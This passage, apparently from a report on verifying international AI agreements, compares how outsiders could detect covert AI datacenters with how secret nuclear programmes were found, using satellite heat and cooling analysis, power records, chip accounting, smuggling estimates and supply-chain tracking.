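Better detection nearly eliminates the risk when concealment improves slowly, but barely changes it when concealment improves fastest. For that case, Allison and Herzog recommend restricting the technology itself or reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

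In the model, the chance of detection falls sharply as concealment pulls ahead. When concealment trails by 10 points, others detect 98 percent of attempts, and when it leads by 10 they detect 12 percent. The results therefore depend almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. In the slowest case that happens after about 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7 years of the decade. Multiplying 3.7 by the attempt rate of 0.05 and the 90 percent chance of escape gives the model's value for R, 0.17. The starting scores largely determine when concealment takes the lead, and Allison and Herzog chose them to represent a general view about who is ahead, not from measurements.

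With detection 30 points ahead, as it is at the start, the formula makes discovery practically certain, which is hard to reconcile with the nine unknown Iranian sites. The model also has no delay between an attempt and its discovery, so it would treat Fordow, which outsiders identified after six years, the same as a plant they spotted in its first week. Allison and Herzog offer the model as a heuristic for comparing policies, not as a forecast.

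The selection problem affects the estimated attempt rate, because the rate is checked only against programmes that were discovered. Allison and Herzog estimate 0.05 attempts a year by assuming that each of about ten technically advanced states has a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting a secret programme. They then compare this with the four major secret efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024. The two that began within those 34 years give a rate of about 0.06. If an equal number stayed hidden, the true rate and the expected number of undetected attempts would both be twice as high.

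## Heat, power and satellite images

In Allison and Herzog's model, outsiders have the same chance of detecting any secret programme in a given year, whatever its size. In practice, a larger site uses more electricity, gives off more heat and keeps more equipment outdoors, so it is easier to see from above. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses hundreds of times as much power as a small centrifuge plant, though it can also blend in with legal datacenters.

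### Power and heat

Enriching uranium once took an enormous plant. The gaseous diffusion plant the United States built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War covered 44 acres under one roof, employed about 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. It could enrich enough uranium for about 20 weapons a year. Roughly 2,500 modern centrifuges could do the same work, according to a 2025 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare.

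In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp argues that the centrifuge made small enrichment plants possible. He writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant to enrich uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million (quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, 2025). Kemp thinks nearly any state could develop basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that detecting a secret programme is "enormously difficult".

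According to the paper *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, a plant with about 1,000 machines would draw about 200 kilowatts and cover some 500 square metres, which makes it very hard to spot in satellite images. The paper lists the P-2, a Pakistani centrifuge design, at 5 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A thousand P-2s would therefore supply about 5,000 units a year, roughly enough to turn natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium.

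The table below compares such a plant with other sites, assuming 1.3 kilowatts per H100. Al-Kibar's figure is the heat its reactor would have produced, and Tarmiya's is the capacity of its substation, which the plant may never have fully used.

| Site | Power or heat | H100s that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq | 175 MW | 135,000 |
| Cluster of 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 100,000 |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | 25 MW | 19,000 |
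| Cluster that could break the strictest proposed training ban in a month | 1.3 MW | 1,000 |
| Plant with 1,000 centrifuges | 0.2 MW | 150 |
| Most chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites | 0.02 MW | 16 |

Whether an AI cluster is physically harder to hide than a nuclear site depends on which cluster and which site are compared. Only the smallest clusters in the drafts would use less power than a centrifuge plant that can supply one bomb a year.

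AI chips are also becoming more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that computation per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. If that continued for five years, the capacity of 100,000 H100s would need about 12 megawatts instead of 130. A Google site in Nebraska seems to be following a similar trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Google Omaha* that the site had the capacity of about 199,000 H100s in September 2026, on 237 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch expects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, which would cut the power per H100-equivalent by almost two thirds.

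If a treaty fixed its limit in FLOP, the smallest site that could exceed the limit would therefore need less power every year. The power needed for enrichment fell much more when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion.

### Heat seen from orbit

Thermal satellites measure the infrared light that warm surfaces give off. The free images from Landsat 8, an American satellite, have pixels 100 metres across. Strong midday sun delivers about 10 megawatts to a square of that size, or 50 times the heat from a plant with 1,000 centrifuges. Most nuclear facilities are therefore too cool to show up in these images, as Arms Control Wonk (2015) reported. Jinkouhe, a huge Chinese gaseous diffusion plant, does show up because it is so hot and large.

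A cluster of 100,000 H100s gives off 13 times as much heat as the midday sun delivers to one of those pixels, so it could stand out too. However, most of that heat leaves as warm air or vapour, which thermal satellites detect poorly. Sharper sensors would help, and in March 2026 the commercial operator SatVu launched a thermal satellite with pixels as small as 3.5 metres. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* expects this satellite to show useful detail on buildings, but leaves testing that to future research.

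Military sensors may already detect much fainter heat than public satellites can. According to AFP's *New North Korean uranium plant in operation* (2014), the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo quoted an unnamed official as saying that South Korean and American infrared cameras had picked up heat from new centrifuges at Yongbyon. Even if the official was right, the cameras were watching a building inside a complex that both countries already knew about, four years after North Korea had shown visitors centrifuges there.

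Heat also escapes through water. According to *Uranium Signatures*, a technical text on the defence website GlobalSecurity, warming a modest river by about 0.1°C would be detectable in the far infrared. Al-Kibar's 25 megawatts would have warmed a river by that much only if the river carried about 60 cubic metres a second or less, and the Euphrates normally carries several times as much. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would warm a river of about 300 cubic metres a second by the same amount. Al-Kibar never started up, so it had no heat to detect when the agencies were trying to identify it. An AI cluster would also give off little heat until the state was ready to train.

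### Counting cooling units

The most detailed public search for AI datacenters, run by Epoch, uses ordinary satellite photographs. Epoch's researchers usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements, databases or social media, and then look for it in the images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also come across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta site.

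Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features that together distinguish an AI datacenter from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch, told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that cooling is a very useful clue to power consumption, which the team can use to estimate computing capacity and cost.

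The team identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and measures the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Multiplying that estimate by the number of units gives the site's cooling capacity. The team uses this capacity to work out the power of the computing equipment, and then the number of chips, based on which chips the owner probably uses.

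Analysts counted seven cooling towers at one building of Google's Omaha site, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which the industry's standard conversion puts at about 212 megawatts, within 1 percent of the estimate.

Results are usually less precise than that. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate. Where the team could check against another figure, such as a known number of chips, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. However, Epoch had adjusted the model to fit those same figures, so it may do worse on new sites. Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes bigger errors. When the researchers took the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5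 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method also does not yet work on Amazon's standard datacenters, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

By November 2025, Epoch AI had mapped 13 large American sites with a combined capacity of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15 percent of the 15 million delivered worldwide (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By 3 December 2026, its researchers estimated their coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent.

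These percentages don't measure how well outsiders can find secret sites. Epoch has not tried to find every datacenter. It looks at the largest sites first, covers mostly the United States and leaves out most datacenters that opened before 2024. The owners of the sites it has mapped were not hiding them, and many had announced them or filed public permits, which a government hiding a site would not do. Epoch says its main gap is the many datacenters below 100 megawatts, and even a covert cluster of 100,000 H100s would be only slightly above that size.

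### Ajman and Memphis

FAS tested what satellite images add to company statements in two case studies. One was a planned 100-megawatt datacenter at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced the project's start on 15 October 2024, and an image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images showed progress more accurately than the press release did.

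The second case was Colossus, the datacenter in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 AI chips. The analyst identified three substations there, two of which had capacities published by the local utility. The third looked about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the analyst inferred another 150 megawatts, which a utility statement supported. The cooling equipment gave a much wider estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts for the whole site. That is consistent with the published 300 megawatts, but an inspector could not use it to determine whether a site had broken a limit of, say, 250 megawatts.

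Images have also shown xAI exceeding a numerical limit. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs taken by April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and by October a satellite image showed 12. A treaty inspector would hope to do something similar, but the location of Colossus was publicly known, and the country allowed the flight.

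The study covers only two sites, both well documented, and it is not an independent check of Epoch's methods because the FAS analyst had worked on Epoch's project. The analyst concludes that satellite images are good for following the construction of datacenters but poor for finding unknown ones. The buildings can be too generic to recognise, and once one is finished there is little to observe except parked cars. Cooling and electrical equipment may also be indoors, as substations often are in China and the Gulf.

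Tracking construction by satellite helps with covert sites too, because images taken before anyone was suspicious can be useful later. Iran Watch published images of Natanz that show two underground halls, each about 190 by 170 metres, under construction. American analysts lacked sharp early images of al-Kibar. Today the European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images with 10-metre pixels, which show cleared land and new buildings. An agency that received a tip about a building could use these images to work out when construction started. If it also had sharper images from the right months, it might estimate the number of server racks, because the foundations can show where the rows will go.

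But images of construction rarely show what a building is for. A May 2024 image of Ajman shows two fenced yards with vehicles and materials, and no official announcement had yet said the site would be a datacenter.

### Where detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence on satellite detection is a program for picking out datacenters, a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every datacenter in its sample above 10 megawatts, which by Koopmanschap and Barten's rounded figures is the size of a cluster of roughly 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller ones, at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

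Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the total number of sites, so it is hard to judge from the perfect score how reliable the classifier is. If the sample had 20 large sites, a classifier that misses one large site in ten would still find all 20 about one time in eight. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are invisible, since a classifier that finds a third of them would miss four in a row about one time in five. No site in the sample was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could begin to fail at any size in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis.

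Cooling equipment is also a physical reason to expect a change at around that size. Datacenters of 10 megawatts usually have arrays of cooling towers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A building that holds 10,000 H100s covers only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so an array beside such a small building looks odd. A datacenter with 1,000 chips usually has the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

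Satellites could therefore see a site large enough to violate either of the two loosest drafts, but could not reliably identify a 1,000-chip site, which would be enough to violate the strictest.

Electricity records might also help inspectors find a hidden datacenter, because datacenters draw almost the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But a steady load doesn't prove that a building holds AI chips. Smelters, paper mills, cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines run steadily too. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Utilities hold the records, so an outside agency would need a spy or the cooperation of the country it suspected. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much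 as 5,500 American homes, and doubt that power use would reveal a site of that size. This matters most if a state can split a cluster into several small sites.

### One covert site among a thousand

A covert datacenter can hide among many more legal facilities than a covert enrichment plant can. Fuhrmann's dataset lists only 253 nuclear plants, including closed ones.

Nobody knows exactly how many large datacenters there are. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who put the number above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, with 70 percent confidence. Pilz and Heim thought this was probably an undercount, because they lacked data on Chinese sites and companies' private datacenters. The number is almost certainly higher now, since AI companies have spent heavily on new datacenters since 2023. New sites are also larger. Epoch estimated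 that the leading datacenters of mid-2024 had the capacity of 100,000 H100s, and that the largest in 2026 would have the capacity of 1.4 million. A covert cluster of 100,000 H100s would have been one of the world's biggest in 2024, but it is no longer unusual.

Suppose there are 1,000 large datacenters, one of them covert, and a test that always flags the covert one but also flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag about 50 innocent sites as well as the covert one, so each flagged site would have a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2 percent, of being the covert one. The 5 percent is only an illustration, since Koopmanschap and Barten don't report a false-alarm rate for Clymer's classifier.

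Real analysts would also not know whether a covert site existed. If they put the chance at 10 percent, the probability that a given flagged site was covert would fall to about 0.2 percent.

A second test can help a great deal. If it also flagged 5 percent of innocent sites, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, only two or three of the 50 innocent sites would fail both. That would leave three or four suspects, each with a nearly 30 percent chance of being the covert site. In practice the errors are often related. A cryptocurrency mine, for instance, would look suspicious in both a cooling survey and an electricity survey, because it uses a lot of power and has to get rid of the heat. A purchase record or an informant would be more useful as a second test, because an innocent site that looks suspicious from above is no more likely than any other innocent site to be reported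 by a worker.

The problem also gets worse as the permitted size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that between 1,325 and 30,000 datacenters are larger than 1 megawatt. The same 5 percent error rate would produce 66 to 1,500 false alarms. Millions of ordinary commercial customers have loads similar to that of a 100-kilowatt datacenter.

If a treaty required states to declare every large datacenter, analysts could rule out many of these false alarms by checking suspected sites against the official list. This would help most with large sites, which satellites can find. But Scher and Thiergart point out that such a rule would also cover government datacenters that run classified networks, which states would be reluctant to let inspectors visit. They also cite a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of datacenter power use. If a treaty required declarations only from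 sites with AI chips, most legal datacenters would be missing from the list, and analysts could not use it to clear them.

Inspectors could check 50 false alarms if they had access to the sites. The IAEA visited about twice as many places in two months before the invasion of Iraq, and an inspector inside a datacenter can quickly see whether it has racks of AI servers. A great power might accept a few visits a year to sensitive sites, but probably not 50, especially if inspectors found nothing on 49 or more of them.

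### Disguised, underground and undersea sites

The studies of cooling and power mostly concern datacenters that nobody tried to hide. No government or researcher has published a test in which one team hid a cluster and another searched for it.

The most detailed study, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), considers whether outsiders would detect a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed in coastal waters. It assumes the cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Real undersea datacenters are much smaller. Microsoft's best-known trial, off the Orkney Islands in Scotland, used 240 kilowatts, and a partly submerged Chinese datacenter off Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

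Teague and colleagues find that satellites would probably not notice the heat in most coastal waters, because it would warm the surface by less than natural variation. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 kilometres, but that station produced about 5,900 megawatts and released the water at the surface. Underwater microphones might do a little better, since electrical transformers hum constantly. By the study's estimate, a microphone would have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres of the site, which usually means inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms make a similar hum, so analysts who heard it would still not know its source. A sonar survey of the seabed could identify the source, but an alert state would notice the survey vessel unless the treaty had provided for it.

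Construction of an undersea site would be much more visible. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the few shipyards that can build large pressure vessels. Repairs would give outsiders more chances to detect the site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and many common faults in such clusters need hands-on repair. Teague and colleagues therefore think a treaty violator is unlikely to choose the seabed. Their calculations are order-of-magnitude estimates, and nobody has checked them against a large undersea site, because none exists.

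They think a state could more easily hide a cluster underground or in a building that looks like ordinary industry, because the construction would attract less attention. Such sites might be easier to find once running. They give no probabilities, and the comparison takes up only a paragraph of their paper.

Images of the tunnelling at Fordow did not reveal the plant's purpose, and a buried AI site would be just as ambiguous during construction. Analysts should have more evidence once the chips were running. At 200 watts each, Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges would have used less than a megawatt, whereas a buried cluster of 100,000 H100s would have to release about 200 times as much heat somewhere above ground.

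Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders would find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them. If a state was trying to hide them, they say, covert sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They do not estimate the odds that concealment would succeed. They also acknowledge that they looked only briefly at active concealment and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests.

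## Purchase records and chip counts

A state that hides a building still has to get the equipment from somewhere. Sellers, banks, shipping firms and customs offices keep records of what they handle, and the buyer does not control most of these organisations. Foreign governments have used such records to find secret nuclear programmes, but usually only after something else had made them suspicious of the buyer.

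### Iraq's suppliers

Iraq's orders for calutron parts alerted nobody, because none of the parts was under export control. Its centrifuge programme needed more specialised help, and much of that came from Germany. Engineers who had worked on centrifuges for Urenco, a European enrichment company, sold Iraq designs and advice. A German firm supplied flow-forming machines, which stretch metal into thin seamless tubes. Rocket makers also use these machines, so the sale was not proof of a centrifuge programme. A German court convicted one of the engineers, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason in 1999, eight years after inspectors began dismantling the programme.

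One purchase raised the alarm when an American manufacturer reported an order for capacitors of a type suitable for firing nuclear detonators. American and British agents let the deal continue to catch the buyers, and British customs officers seized the capacitors at Heathrow airport in March 1990. The seizure was good evidence that Iraq wanted a bomb, but it did not lead anyone to the centrifuge site at Rashdiya.

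Largely because of Iraq, the main nuclear exporters agreed in 1992 to control a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. The purchase of a controlled item is only a reason to investigate, though. In 2002, for example, American analysts mistook rocket tubes for centrifuge parts.

### Libya's order from the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, spent the 1970s and 1980s building a chain of foreign suppliers for his country's enrichment programme. He then used those suppliers to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

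Libya bought centrifuges slowly, according to the IAEA's 2008 account. Khan offered it the machines in January 1984, but officials thought the technology too demanding for the country. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an early design and parts for 200 more, but it did not successfully test one until October 2000. It then ordered 5,000 of a more advanced model, the L-2, and later doubled the order. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), from the British defence research institute RUSI, estimates that 10,000 centrifuges required about a million parts.

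The network spread the work among suppliers in 13 countries. About half a dozen workshops made or assembled the main components, and Khan's associates chose each one for its materials and machinery, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. The best known was Scope, a Malaysian engineering firm. Its parent company supplied tools to the oil industry, and centrifuges have many uses outside the nuclear industry, as The Washington Times (2004) noted. The Institute for Science and International Security later obtained hundreds of the network's business papers. In *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*, it remarks on how easily the network bought goods, some on dual-use lists, and how openly buyers and sellers wrote to each other.

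Other Libyan purchases escaped notice. In 1986 Libya bought a mobile plant for processing uranium from a Japanese company through an intermediary, and in 2000 and 2001 it imported about two tonnes of the uranium gas that centrifuges spin. Although Libya had been under IAEA safeguards since 1980, it reported none of this to the agency until it announced its secret programme in December 2003.

By then the United States and Britain had caught one of the shipments. In late September 2003 their intelligence services learned that a German freighter, the BBC China, was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*. The ship's manifest did not list the parts. With the shipping company's help, the Americans diverted the vessel to Taranto, Italy, where the authorities removed five containers on 4 October. By one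 account, they gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted.

They could be that precise because they had informants inside the network. The ship's papers listed no centrifuge parts. The shipment was the fourth from the Malaysian factory, and large quantities of L-2 parts had been reaching Libya since December 2002.

According to Arms Control Today, the searchers missed another container on the same ship, which held parts for the L-2, the IAEA's name for Khan's second centrifuge design in Libya. The container reached Libya in March 2004, four months after UN inspections there began, and the Libyans reported it themselves (Business Recorder). The seizure did lead to a raid in Johannesburg, where investigators found a system for running 1,000 centrifuges. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* says the finished plant could have made enough uranium for several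 bombs a year. That looks high, since a thousand L-2s would make enough for roughly one.

Libya received no rotating parts for the 10,000 centrifuges it ordered, and much of the equipment it did receive was barely unpacked. The CIA believed that A. Q. Khan had charged $100 million, while the Libyans thought the price was $200 million.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost far more. At the 2025 price of $250,000 for an eight-chip server, the servers alone would come to about $3.1 billion, which is hard to pay without banks noticing. But the 1,000 H100s that could break the strictest proposed ban in a month would cost about $31 million, less than a third of the lower figure for Libya. The buyer would also need much less skill, because servers arrive assembled and tested. Libya needed three years to get one centrifuge working, while CoreWeave, an American cloud company, says it installed more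 than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer chips within weeks of getting access to finished buildings. A government that discovers an illicit chip order may therefore have only weeks to act on it.

### The chip supply chain

An AI chip maker has far fewer alternative suppliers than Khan, who could replace one workshop with another. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short wavelengths of light to print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

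Koopmanschap and Barten propose recording every new AI chip at the factory and tracking it through testing and packaging into a monitored datacenter. They think this would work today because few plants are involved, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. But they consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. They also don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is probably the harder problem.

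Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret datacenters, partly because a state could divide a training run among several sites. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared datacenter and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Alternatively, future chips could reply to servers around the world, and the reply times would show roughly where each chip is, since signals take longer to travel further. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies, so the chips would have to be very hard to tamper with.

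### Counting the world's AI chips

Chip accounting compares the number of chips made with the number whose location is known. No international body does this. The closest public substitute is *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates by Epoch AI. Using these estimates, Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belonged to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown.

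Koopmanschap and Barten give these figures in chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes one million H100-equivalents as about 5 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The difference matters when counting boxes in a warehouse, because each of Nvidia's recent chips has more computing power than one H100.

Epoch AI infers the totals from company accounts. It divides chip makers' revenue by estimated prices to get the number sold, then splits the sales among customers using company statements and analysts' estimates. Nvidia says, for example, that a handful of very large technology companies provide about half of its datacenter revenue. In April 2026 Epoch corrected its failure to subtract Oracle's chips from the untraced group, which had inflated that group by about a million H100-equivalents, enough for ten clusters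 of 100,000.

A treaty body with access to manufacturers' records should do much better. Inspectors can count chips one by one, whereas a nuclear plant has to weigh and sample material as it flows through pipes. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Counting chips by serial number avoids this kind of error. The difficulty is keeping track of the chips after they leave the factory.

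### Why a known owner is not enough

A chip counts as traced if Epoch AI thinks it knows the buyer, but companies often build datacenters outside their home countries. Epoch's *FAQ* says that it does not estimate which countries the chips are in, and that its map of large datacenters covers only a minority of the world's computing capacity. Epoch also counts most chips as sold when the maker delivers them to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so chips counted as sold can be in transit or storage for months.

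Ownership also does not show who is using a chip. Epoch counts rented computing capacity as the cloud company's, although OpenAI and Anthropic train their models largely on rented chips. In September 2026, Epoch began publishing separate estimates of use by five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing capacity unless sellers have to identify their customers.

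The number of untraced chips still sets an upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, provided every traced chip is where its owner says it is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the untraced 4.5 million too, leaving about a million. This seems reasonable, since Epoch AI thinks that much of the untraced group belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies. Tesla alone has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents.

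A million is still a very loose limit. That many H100s, running at 40 percent of rated speed, would perform 10^27 FLOP in about a month, which would violate even the most permissive proposed ban. To rule out a secret cluster of 1,000 H100s, accountants would have to trace all but 0.005 percent of the world's stock.

The limit also assumes that the traced owners are not helping the suspect state hide chips. This is reasonable for a middle-sized state, which probably has little influence over Microsoft or Google, but not for the United States, where the largest owners are based, or China, whose chips Epoch mostly assigns to the country as a whole. If a great power quietly took over 100,000 H100-equivalents from a domestic cloud company, the accounts would still show the correct owner, and the missing chips would be only 0.6 percent of the traced total. To catch this, inspectors would have to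 visit the company's datacenters and count its chips.

### How many chips have gone astray

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling since then gives some evidence of how many chips can disappear from the legal market. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents reaching China illegally by the end of 2025, or about 3 percent of the world's stock. An estimate from CNAS (2025), an American think tank, covers only 2024, and ChinaTalk extended it through 2025.

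| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled to China | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are similar partly because they share a method. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS approach for one half of its calculation. That half multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells, which gives about 700,000. The other half adds up alleged thefts and diversions, totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives about 530,000.

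Both depend on guesses. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch based its estimate partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The individual cases are more informative about a secret cluster. The largest is that of the server maker Supermicro, where American prosecutors charged several employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch estimates that these servers held about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of them in China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia's checks found the equivalent of only some 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000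 would be roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents. Both cases are still allegations, and Epoch says it is possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. If the figures are right, however, each case involves enough chips for a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

Checks at the time of sale have not always worked either. One $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch lists the order's 2,400 chips among the smuggling cases.

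These numbers may overstate what a state could obtain under a treaty that registered each chip, because the smugglers faced no such treaty. They may also understate it, because a government collecting chips for a secret cluster would not advertise, and investigators would lose half of their evidence. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, and dealers there advertise them. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

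### Chips bought before a treaty

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went into a monitored datacenter, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would cover all chips made before then, currently about 20 million H100-equivalents.

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in South Africa and North Korea, which had both produced nuclear material before inspections began. Isotopes in plutonium and reactor graphite change in predictable ways, so scientists can estimate when a plutonium sample was separated and how much plutonium a graphite reactor has made over its lifetime. A declared datacenter contains no physical trace of chips that its owner bought and put somewhere else.

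Inspectors would have to rely on sales records instead. Most states that might cheat don't control the records for chips designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC, which is an advantage over tracking plutonium. The records become unreliable when chips pass through resellers. A government that expected a treaty could also buy chips through intermediaries during negotiations.

A hidden stock of chips would lose value faster than hidden uranium. Uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, while chips fail, and newer ones do more computation with the same electricity. But two of the drafts, by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would also cap chip production. If the caps worked, chips hidden before the treaty would stay competitive for longer because fewer new ones would be made.

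### Chips a state makes itself

A state that makes its own chips leaves no foreign sales record. Huawei, a Chinese technology company, reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. China legally received about a million Nvidia chips that year. A 910B is roughly a third as fast as Nvidia's H100, so Huawei's 2024 output equaled about 65,000 H100s. That is modest compared with the largest American clusters, but about 65 times what a state would need to break the strictest draft ban in a month. Huawei's output has probably grown since.

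Foreign suppliers still have some influence over Chinese production. In 2024 TSMC stopped shipments to a Chinese customer after a component it had made for that firm was found in a Huawei AI processor. The discovery showed that Huawei still depended partly on TSMC, but also that a barred buyer had evaded controls at the stage of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that no state could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips, because such factories are too large and complex. They expect this to change if treaties have to forbid much smaller clusters, since simpler chips would then be enough to break the treaty. Even so, they think inspectors would find the factory more easily than the datacenter.

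China could declare an existing factory and under-report its output, so it would not need a secret one. If Huawei had hidden 2 percent of its 2024 production, that would have been 4,000 chips, or about 1,300 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would need to be at the factory continuously, counting silicon wafers as they went in and chips as they came out. They would also have to test the rejects, because a factory could record working chips as defective.

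The IAEA has tried something similar with the centrifuges Iran makes itself. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it monitored the workshops that made their rotors. Iran stopped cooperating with that monitoring in 2021, and the agency says it can no longer establish how many centrifuges the country has made. A Chinese factory could also shut out chip inspectors, who would know immediately that something was wrong, but not how many chips were going where.

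### Transformers, cooling units and generators

A cluster of 100,000 H100s also needs transformers and cooling units for 130 to 150 megawatts. An ordinary commercial operator would also buy diesel generators, perhaps 45 to 75 of them, each supplying 2 to 3 megawatts. A covert site could do without generators because training software regularly saves its progress, so a power cut would delay the run but not ruin it.

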